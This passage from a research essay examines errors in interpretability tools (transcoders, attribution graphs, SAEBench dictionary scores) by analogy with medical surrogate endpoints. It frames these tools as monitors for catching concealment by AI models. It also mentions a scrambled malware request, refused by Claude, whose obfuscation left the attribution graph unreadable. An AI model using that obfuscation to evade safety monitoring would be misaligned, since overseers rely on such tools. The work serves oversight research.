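The strength of an intervention can also affect which circuits are found. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2's input and found that the circuits changed as they increased the noise amplitude, with the overlap between circuits varying most at around 0.2. Anyone reporting a circuit should therefore give the strength of the intervention as well as its type.

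They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. The average result for resampled prompts clearly fails that standard. More data might reduce the instability, but not if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

A circuit is a set of connections, not a single value, so instead of an error bar, researchers could report how often each connection appears across resamples. If 12 connections appeared in at least 95 of 100 circuits and another 30 appeared less consistently, a reader could rely on the 12 and treat the others as doubtful.

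### What the transcoder fails to reproduce

These circuits summarise a model's behaviour over many prompts, while an attribution graph explains a single one. Such a graph has five main sources of error, roughly in the order in which they arise:

1. The transcoder reproduces the model's activity imperfectly.
2. The method holds attention patterns fixed.
3. Pruning removes parts of the graph.
4. People label the features, sometimes wrongly.
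5. The replacement model may work differently from the original.

Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest transcoder on an 18-layer research model, and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they ran the research model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs and without adding the errors back, it chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. They had left out easy prompts, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

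Error nodes limit attribution graphs most on unusual prompts. In one example, a user asks Claude to write malware that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters and capitals of the request, and Claude refuses. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them.

A developer might well want to study this kind of prompt, because attackers disguise their requests. It would be hard to tell from the average reconstruction error on ordinary text that the graph was nearly useless on such a prompt. The context of use for a graph should therefore name the kinds of prompt it covers, and the developer should check the share of error nodes for each kind.

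Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, reproduced and extended the method in 2025. They also found that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

### Why frozen attention is not a random error

In one prompt, the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally, and the text breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude continues with "Sally". The attribution graph correctly shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but this is unhelpful because the graph takes the model's attention as given and doesn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another.

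Freezing attention introduces an error that averaging repeated runs can't reduce, because every run leaves the reasons for the attention pattern out of the graph. Unlike random error, it also has no standard deviation to include in the uncertainty budget.

Suppose that removing a feature lowers the probability of an answer by 0.10 with attention frozen and by 0.35 when attention can respond. The difference of 0.25 is a bias, and its size and direction may vary between features. A researcher who added, say, 0.05 to the uncertainty budget to account for attention would have no basis for that number.

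A chemist would either correct for the bias or narrow the measurand, here by reporting only the effect of a feature while attention stays fixed. Correcting for the bias means repeating the intervention with attention free to change and including the uncertainty of that correction. The tests that Ameisen and colleagues ran on their graphs can't supply the correction, because they kept attention frozen in those as well.

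In Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the researchers found a way to recover much of the missing explanation. An attention head decides where to look by calculating a score for each pair of positions. If x is the activation vector at the position that is looking and y the vector at the position it might look at, the score is

score = xᵀWy

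where W is a fixed matrix. The researchers write x and y as sums of dictionary features and multiply out the product. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for bias and reconstruction error, and they can see which pairs made the head attend to a word.

In the Aunt Sally example, an important pair linked features at the second "Aunt" to a feature at "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed that feature in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found heads that attended to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. The original graph had shown only that the model answered "B" because "B" appeared in the prompt.

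To keep track of individual heads, the improved method uses sparse autoencoders at each layer instead of transcoders, so the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to the other words. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes hid much of the computation that identified the correct answer.

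### Influence, pruning and the two graph scores

Even a graph without these problems would be too large to read, so researchers need a way to rank its nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. The resulting matrix A gives the share of each node's input that comes directly from every other node. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along paths of two steps, and so on:

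B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B adds up all the paths from one node to another, and the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

In a hypothetical chain, a word in the prompt activates feature 1, feature 1 activates feature 2, and feature 2 produces the answer. Each step gets 80% of its input from the previous one and 20% from an error node. The influence of the word on the answer is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The error nodes account for the other 0.49.

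Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of readable parts. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that influence the answer most. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to words in the prompt rather than to error nodes. It is stricter because one unexplained step rules out a whole path. In the chain, the completeness score is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.51.

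Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for a representative prompt about interviews with patent examiners:

| Replacement model, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but the replacement scores differ much more, and path length probably explains most of that difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Treating the graphs as simple chains would give replacement scores of about 0.60 (0.80 to the power of 2.3) and 0.40 (0.78 to the power of 3.7), close to the actual scores. The match may be partly luck, since the lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

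The default setting for pruning keeps about 80% of the total influence on the answer and usually reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten. For a prompt about an acronym, stricter pruning had this effect:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Here the pruned nodes count as errors. Of the five sources, pruning is the easiest to check, because the researcher still has the full graph and can look up anything the pruned one leaves out. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, did something similar for image-generating models. Before they drop any edges, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input (apart from a constant), so they can calculate how much error pruning adds. With their default settings, pruning raised the average relative error by about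 4 percentage points.

### Why a replacement score is not an uncertainty

A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the graph is unexplained. It doesn't mean 61% confidence in the graph or an error of ±39%. If a chemist identifies 61% of the material in a powder, the remaining 39% isn't the uncertainty of the lead content, because the chemist may know the amount of lead very precisely or may have missed lead in the unidentified part. The unexplained 39% of a graph could likewise be unimportant grammar or the step that caused the model to refuse.

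The replacement score also doesn't measure whether the replacement model uses the same mechanism as the original model. A transcoder that reproduced every activation exactly, but by a different mechanism, would produce a graph with no error nodes and a replacement score of 1. A graph for the Aunt Sally example could also score 1 while leaving out the reason for the answer.

A design choice can raise the score while making the graph less faithful. For a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in, the graph from separate transcoders contains a chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this makes the graph easier to read but gives it a different causal structure. If the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the shorter graph misrepresents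 that process.

The replacement score also does not always improve when other measures of quality do. Lindsey and colleagues further trained a set of transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The gap fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

*Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (Krasnovsky, 2025) proposes another single number, which rises when the parts of a circuit agree and work together as a whole. It takes little compute, but the evidence so far comes from an artificial six-node circuit. It also has no interval, so it couldn't replace an uncertainty budget even if it turned out to predict mistakes.

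### Labels that are slightly wrong

Ameisen and colleagues found many labelling errors when they studied how models add two-digit numbers. They could test every feature on all 10,000 sums, which showed exactly what it responded to. For instance, after reading example texts, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They suspect that labels for vaguer concepts, such as subtly different kinds of refusal, are much worse.

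Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all of them. To get readable graphs, they group features with similar roles by hand, and different people might group them differently.

A wrong label has no standard deviation, so it can't go into a root sum of squares, but researchers can estimate how often labels are wrong. They could give several people a random sample of labeled features, ask each person to predict which new texts will activate those features, and report the share of failures alongside the graph.

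### Whether the replacement model works like the original

The last source of error, and the hardest to deal with, is that the replacement model's mechanisms may differ from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree of match mechanistic faithfulness, and they tested it in several ways.

In one test on 20 prompts, researchers removed each feature in the graph and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The average rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72, so features with a larger predicted influence usually had a larger effect. But a rank correlation compares only order, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every effect were half as large as predicted. The researchers also ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, because their influence scores have no sign.

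When researchers freeze attention, the direct effect of one feature on the next agrees with the graph almost automatically because of how they build the graph. A real test has to check effects further along the path. If feature A activates B, and B activates C, then suppressing A should also weaken C.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same small change to the original model and to the local replacement model, and compared how the two responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two responses of equal size whose directions differed by 37 degrees would give the same figures. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The direction of the response got gradually worse, while its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the frozen scaling factors in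 the replacement model cause the errors in size.

This seems to conflict with their case studies, where interventions usually had the expected effect, but those tests were more forgiving. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, often reversed the features' activations instead of just removing them, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A chemist who tried several settings and picked the best would have to repeat the test on new samples before claiming the accuracy measured at that setting.

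Researchers tested an attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59 by suppressing features in Claude. When they suppressed features for the final digit 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit, which fits the graph. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given a number ending in 2, but Claude answered 91. The graph correctly identified the pathway that produced the last digit, but the researchers couldn't use it to predict the digit reliably.

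In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism while reproducing the right outputs. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, so each output depends on only one input. Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, but made about 5% of the training examples the same list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

The transcoder learned a special feature for that list, although the original model processes it like any other. The sparsity penalty favours this one feature over three for the three 1s. The output is correct, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the problem.

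The difference appears when the input changes. Suppose the special feature's activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, and the feature adds that activation to each of the first three outputs. For (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (0.5, 1, 1), the original model returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) unless other features make up the shortfall. In a graph, the second output would falsely appear to depend on the first input.

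Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian as well as its outputs. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so training would penalize the special feature even on the list it gets right. This removed the feature in the toy model, but Olah asks readers to treat the results with low confidence. He also doubts that an exact match is desirable in a real model, where overlapping features blur the Jacobian. Having to match the model layer by layer also leaves a transcoder less room for a different mechanism than matching only the final answer would.

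Researchers could measure part of this gap and include it in an uncertainty budget. Suppose they remove 200 features, chosen at random from graphs for similar prompts, compare the change in the original model's answer with the predicted change, and find that the real effects average 70% of the predicted ones, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A predicted effect of 0.40 would become 0.28 after correction, with a standard uncertainty of 0.06, or 0.28 ± 0.12 at a coverage factor of 2. The correction would apply only to prompts like the ones tested, so the scrambled malware request would need its own.

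## Surrogate endpoints and the scores used to rank dictionaries

Measuring a tool's errors directly takes a lot of work, so researchers who design dictionaries usually rank them by quicker scores, such as reconstruction error. These scores stand in for what people want from a dictionary, which might be catching concealment or editing a model safely. Drug researchers similarly rely on surrogate endpoints, which are markers measured in place of the outcome that matters to patients, and they have decades of experience with how this goes wrong.

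### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. People with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors in the 1980s expected drugs that suppressed the beats to save lives. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats well.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 centres began assigning patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six early heartbeats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of how doctors have used the trial since.

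Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly and kept only those who responded. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting which. The marker had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the comparison. If suppressing early beats prevented deaths, the benefit should have been easiest to see in these patients.

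The organisers stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many of the treated patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the totals after an average of ten months, and the causes were:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
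| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The death rate was about 2.4 times as high among patients taking the drugs. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting or needing a pacemaker, were equally common in both groups, so a trial that measured only those would have missed the harm. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that part of the trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who did not take it.

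People can also generalize too far from a failure like this, because evidence that a marker fails applies to a particular context of use, just as evidence that it works does. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the warning about flecainide to heart conditions that CAST never studied.

### A later failure and a surrogate that held up

Cholesterol looked like a safer marker. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by about 30%, and trials had linked that reduction to longer survival. Torcetrapib, taken with a statin, lowered LDL cholesterol and raised HDL, the "good" kind. *Effects of torcetrapib in patients at high risk for coronary events* (2007) describes a randomised trial in 15,067 people that ended early because deaths and cardiac events were more common among patients taking torcetrapib.

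The drug raised blood pressure, which was the obvious explanation for the harm, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose systolic pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. The investigators also considered a rise in the hormone aldosterone but reached no firm conclusion.

In a talk printed in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the statistician Thomas Fleming describes a problem he calls bridging, in which researchers validate a marker with one kind of drug and then use it for a drug that works differently.

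Fleming gives colon cancer as an example of a surrogate that succeeded, but concludes that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least." Colon cancer that has reached the lymph nodes returns after surgery in about half of patients. An analysis of 18 randomised trials found that treatments that prevented or delayed its return also improved survival, roughly in proportion. However, recurrence is so close to the final outcome that using it as the endpoint saves researchers only a little time.

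### Why correlation is not enough

In 1996, Fleming and his colleague David DeMets described four ways in which a marker can mislead. Fleming's talk gives examples for most of them:

- **The marker is not on the causal path.** Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to pass on the virus if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Raising the count with interleukin-2 does not reduce transmission.
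- **The treatment blocks only the path through the marker.** If the disease also does harm in other ways, the marker exaggerates the benefit.
- **The treatment works along a path that bypasses the marker.** Gamma-interferon reduced serious infections by 70% in children with a rare immune disorder. It had no effect on the bacterial killing that researchers had considered using as the endpoint.
- **The treatment has other effects that the marker does not capture.** Fleming puts CAST in this group.

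A trial in people with kidney failure shows how convincing a misleading correlation can be. It compared a high and a standard dose of a drug that raises hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. In both groups, an increase of ten points in hematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly ten points more than the standard dose did, so researchers might have expected at least 25% fewer deaths in the high-dose group, but its death rate was 30% higher.

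At the same hematocrit, then, a patient on the high dose had roughly 1.7 times the risk of one on the standard dose (1.30 / 0.75). This violates a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989:

P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

Once you know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment they received should not help you predict their outcome any better. The marker has to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

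Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, prove that a marker can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each treatment group and still give the wrong direction for the treatment's effect. Their argument also covers yes-or-no markers, such as polyps in the colon. Suppose that cancer arises only from polyps. Of 100 untreated people, 40 have polyps, and 5% of those 40 get cancer, which makes two cases. A drug halves the number of people with polyps but triples the cancer risk for those who still have them. Of 100 treated people, 20 have polyps and 15% of those 20 get cancer, so the drug raises the number of cases from two to three.

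Prentice's condition is hard to check because a single trial shows only the net effect. A hidden benefit and a hidden harm could cancel out and make the marker look perfect. Statisticians therefore prefer to compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the marker also have larger effects on the outcome. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a German health institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between these effects lies entirely above 0.85, and invalid if the interval lies entirely below 0.70. Researchers should validate the surrogate separately for each class of drug.

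Regulators often accept surrogate endpoints without a meta-analysis connecting a treatment's effect on the marker to its effect on patients. More than half of the non-cancer surrogates on an FDA list had no such analysis (Craven 2024, *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes*).

### How often the promised benefit appears

Cancer drugs provide the best record of what happens after a regulator accepts a surrogate. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint and asks it to confirm the benefit later. In *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials for approvals that the FDA had converted to regular ones. Twenty-five of the trials (32%) showed that patients lived longer, and the other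 52 relied on surrogates again. After a median of five more years, a survival benefit had emerged for only seven more approved uses.

Many trials were not designed to measure survival, so the other drugs did not necessarily fail. The sample also leaves out approvals that companies withdrew, and including them would make the record look worse.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, received a cancer drug while it was under accelerated approval. About 45% got a drug that extends survival, and 17% got one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, but three approvals accounted for 68% of them. Accepting surrogates therefore extended many patients' lives, but most patients got a drug with no demonstrated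 survival benefit.

Even so, the share of trials with survival as the primary endpoint fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 18.7% in 2021–2025, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

### The scores and what they stand for

SAEBench includes most of the common scores for dictionaries. The last column below is an interpretation of why someone might care about each score.

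| Score | How researchers calculate it | Outcome it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones | The dictionary captures what the model uses |
| Sparsity | Number of features active on each token | A person can read the description |
| Automated interpretability | One language model labels a feature, and another uses the label to predict where it activates | People can trust the labels |
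| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only a few features | The dictionary can detect a concept |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Improvement in a biased classifier after removing the features linked to the bias | A developer can remove an unwanted association |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Damage to one concept's classifier, minus the damage to related ones, after removing features | A developer can remove one concept and leave its neighbours alone |
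| RAVEL | Success at changing one attribute of an entity without changing another | A developer can edit a single fact |

To measure SCR, researchers train a classifier to recognise a profession from biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. The classifier can then rely partly on gender. Suppose it scores 70% on a balanced test, where a classifier trained on unbiased examples scores 90%. If removing the ten dictionary features most associated with gender raises the score to 76%, that closes 6 points of the 20-point gap, and the dictionary's SCR is 0.30.

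TPP starts with a classifier for each of several professions. If removing the features that matter most to the "nurse" classifier lowers its accuracy by 12 points and the others' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is 0.10.

### An audit of the scores

Chanin audited these scores in May 2026, beginning with their repeatability. The audit took one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 features and ran each evaluation five times with different seeds. The dictionary stayed the same, so any variation came from the evaluation. Some of the results were:

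| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, leaving other attributes unchanged | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
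| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for someone who evaluates two dictionaries once each and wants 95% confidence that the gap between them is more than noise:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Here s is the standard deviation. The √2 is there because both scores vary. The factor of 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

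TPP does badly by this standard. With ten features removed, it averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The smallest reliable difference is therefore about 0.04, which is larger than the average score.

Two real dictionaries illustrate the rule. On sparse probing with five datasets, one with 65,000 features averaged 0.722 and one with 16,000 features averaged 0.756. If a researcher had run each dictionary once and got these scores, the gap of 0.034 would have fallen just short of the required 0.035.

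Averaging more runs makes smaller differences detectable. With five runs of each dictionary, the multiplier falls from 3.93 to about 1.5. (Chanin states 1.0, but the audit's own formula gives 1.5.) The required difference is then about 0.013, and the smaller dictionary is clearly ahead.

But on the version with 113 datasets, the two dictionaries tie at 0.763. The smaller dictionary's advantage is real on those five datasets but seems not to extend much beyond them. More seeds would not have revealed this, because repeating an evaluation makes its result more precise but doesn't make the datasets more representative. The rule also ignores variation between training runs, so a researcher comparing two designs has to train several dictionaries of each.

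### Scores that fall as dictionaries improve

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, where the true features are known. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and how well a dictionary's directions match those of the known features. A negative value means dictionaries with closer matches tended to score lower.

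| Score | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features used) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, although with 16 features nearly every dictionary scored above 0.99, which makes good ones hard to tell from mediocre ones. At the usual setting of ten features, TPP scores were unrelated to dictionary quality. SCR looked better at that setting, but when Chanin tested a perfect dictionary, built from the known features, 11 of the 35 trained ones scored higher.

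One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary may need only one feature to represent the unwanted attribute. The test removes ten features, and removing the other nine might do damage. This would also fit the negative correlations when the test removes hundreds.

Automated interpretability and RAVEL had to be left out, because artificial features have no meaning that anyone could put into words.

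For the third part of the audit, Chanin trained four different dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. A good score should rise as training proceeds. TPP fell for all four dictionaries when the test removed 50 or more features, and SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting of ten. The audit's summary that TPP gets worse with training is a little too broad, because TPP rose for all four when the test removed ten or fewer features.

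A harder test used four close variants of the Matryoshka design, with three training seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished differences between the variants from noise: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, two versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and the RAVEL score in the table above. On nine scores, a different variant ranked first for each seed. This would happen with random scores about 38% of the time, so those nine are no worse than chance, but they don't help in choosing a design.

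Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. That seems right for ranking dictionaries, but one check in the audit complicates the recommendation. Chanin shuffled a dictionary's decoder so that each feature still activated on the right texts but pointed in some other feature's direction, which makes the dictionary useless for editing a model.

| Score | Original dictionary | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
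| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |

SCR and TPP detected the damage, but sparse probing and automated interpretability missed it completely because they use only the encoder. RAVEL also detected it and gave repeatable results, so it would be a better choice for a developer who plans to edit a model, although SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B.

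### Dictionaries against simpler tools

All these scores compare dictionaries with one another. CAST compared its drugs with a placebo, but a doctor choosing a treatment also wants to know whether a new drug works better than the existing one. Three pieces of work from 2025 examined whether dictionaries work better than existing methods.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on the 113 datasets that SAEBench later adopted. They picked conditions in which a dictionary might be expected to help, such as very few labelled examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. According to Chanin's summary, plain logistic regression did better than classifiers built on dictionary features. Dictionaries did better on some datasets, but when the researchers added them to a set of ordinary methods and chose the most promising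 method for each dataset, the results did not reliably improve.

*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested ways of steering a model towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Dictionaries also did worse than difference-in-means, which needs only a few lines of code to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

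Google DeepMind's interpretability team then reported on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear classifiers did better than those restricted to a few dictionary features, especially on kinds of requests absent from the training examples. As a result, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Later work reported better results for dictionaries. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the features that detect a concept in the input often differ from those that produce it in the output. Researchers had been choosing features by their labels, which describe inputs. Leaving out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful and competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

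Dictionaries have also done well when nobody knows in advance what to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on numerical representations of texts and selected features that predicted an outcome of interest, such as which headline attracts more clicks. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as methods that asked a language model for ideas, and it used far less computing power.

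The negative results are fairly strong evidence against using a dictionary to detect a concept that a developer can already name and label. They provide much less evidence about whether dictionaries are useful for suggesting hypotheses.

### Which medical failure each mismatch resembles

On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit dictionaries produce excellent reconstructions but poor features. Improving reconstruction in this way is like raising a pregnant woman's CD4 count, because the measure that improves is not what causes the outcome.

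Steering depends on whether a feature activates on the right texts and whether its direction has the right effect on the model. Automated interpretability measures only the first. A dictionary can therefore improve on that score and still steer badly, just as a drug can block one path of a disease and leave another open. The shuffled decoder is an extreme case. It also clearly violates Prentice's condition, because two dictionaries had the same sparse probing score, yet someone editing a model would still need to know which one they had.

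Sparsity has the most in common with CAST. A stronger sparsity penalty gives shorter descriptions, as researchers intend, but it also encourages specific features to absorb general ones. The sparsity score can't show this harm, because a feature that wrongly fails to activate makes the description even sparser.

Gamma-interferon helped children without changing the marker. Similarly, a dictionary could become much better at finding unexpected concepts without scoring any higher on sparse probing, which starts from a list of known concepts.

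Some mismatches don't fit the scheme. TPP with ten features removed is too noisy to work as a measurement, regardless of what it predicts. When a linear classifier beats a dictionary at detecting harmful intent, the dictionary's score may still have been accurate, but the researchers had compared the dictionary with other dictionaries instead of with the best available tool.

### Validating one score for one use

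A developer might want to use sparse probing to choose dictionaries for flagging concealment in chats. No published study has validated a score for that use, but the developer could adapt the method for comparing clinical trials by treating each dictionary as a trial.

1. Define the outcome, such as the share of planted concealment cases that a dictionary's feature catches when it flags 1% of innocent conversations.
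2. Train many dictionaries that differ in design, size and seed.
3. Measure both the score and the outcome for each one.
4. Calculate the correlation between them, with a confidence interval.
5. Check whether dictionaries of different designs do equally well on the outcome when their scores are equal. This is Prentice's condition, with the design as the treatment.
6. Repeat the comparison on a new design before relying on the score to judge it, because of the bridging problem.

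Twenty dictionaries would probably be too few. If the measured correlation were 0.80, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92, which is uncertain under the German thresholds. Even with a correlation of 0.90, the developer would need about 86 dictionaries to put the whole interval above 0.85, and more if many of them were near-copies that differed only in their seed.

Training 86 dictionaries is more practical than running the 86 clinical trials that medical researchers would need. Each of the dictionaries that Chanin trained on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so 86 would take about 1,000 hours.

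A developer who can measure the outcome for 86 dictionaries can probably measure it for the 87th too, and so doesn't need the score. Sparse probing would be worth validating mainly if the outcome took a lot of work to measure, for instance if people had to read thousands of conversations to find real cases of concealment. But the developer would have to repeat that work for each of the 86 dictionaries to find out whether the score could replace it.

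## Deciding whether a tool is good enough

Once a developer has measured how often a dictionary feature misses concealment, it has to decide how many misses to accept. A chemist writes down a limit like this before the experiment, along with the reason for it, which is usually harder to give than the limit itself.

### Where laboratories get their limits

Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues (2015), in *Defining analytical performance specifications*, set out what European laboratory specialists had agreed at a conference in Milan the year before. A limit on a test's error can come from three places:

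1. the effect of the error on patients
2. the natural variation of the substance in the body
3. the state of the art, meaning the best performance that is technically achievable

Evidence about patients is the most convincing. *Setting analytical performance specifications based on outcome studies* (2015) treats it as the standard and every other source as an approximation. But it is hard to get, because a patient's health depends on so much besides the accuracy of one test. Haeckel, Wosniok and Streichert (2015) write in *Optimizing the use of the “state-of-the-art” performance criteria* that the easier versions of this method rest more or less on experts' subjective opinions. Laboratories more often use natural variation because evidence about patients is so hard to get, according to *Internal quality control*.

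A small error in a blood test hardly matters if the level being measured fluctuates much more from day to day. Suppose the test's standard deviation is half that of the natural fluctuation. The combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 times the natural one, so the readings scatter only 12% more than the patient's real levels do. *Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty in Clinical Chemistry* lists limits of this kind. The maximum uncertainty is 14.9% for triglycerides, a type of fat, but only 0.40% for sodium, which the body holds very steady. For glucose, where evidence about patients exists, the maximum is 3%.

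Limits based on natural variation can be too strict for any available method to meet. *Analytical Sigma metrics* warns that such limits are no longer practical tools but targets for the next generation of instruments. Laboratories can then base their limits on the state of the art instead. *External quality control in laboratory medicine* cites a 2017 survey of schemes that check laboratories' results, in which 42% used natural variation and 38% used the state of the art. That leaves at most 20% for everything else, including the evidence about patients that specialists prefer.

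All three sources have counterparts for a dictionary feature, though nobody has published limits derived this way. A developer could base a limit on the harm a missed case does and the hours reviewers have. It could compare the error from changing the seed with how much the feature's activation normally varies between similar conversations. Or it could require the feature to match the best existing tool, although that tool may still miss too much. *Strategies to define performance specifications in laboratory medicine* recommends stating the rationale for every limit and the quality of the evidence behind it, so that readers can tell a measured need from a guess.

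### Total error and the safety margin

Laboratories often combine bias and scatter into one figure before they compare it with a limit:

total error = |bias| + 1.65 × standard deviation

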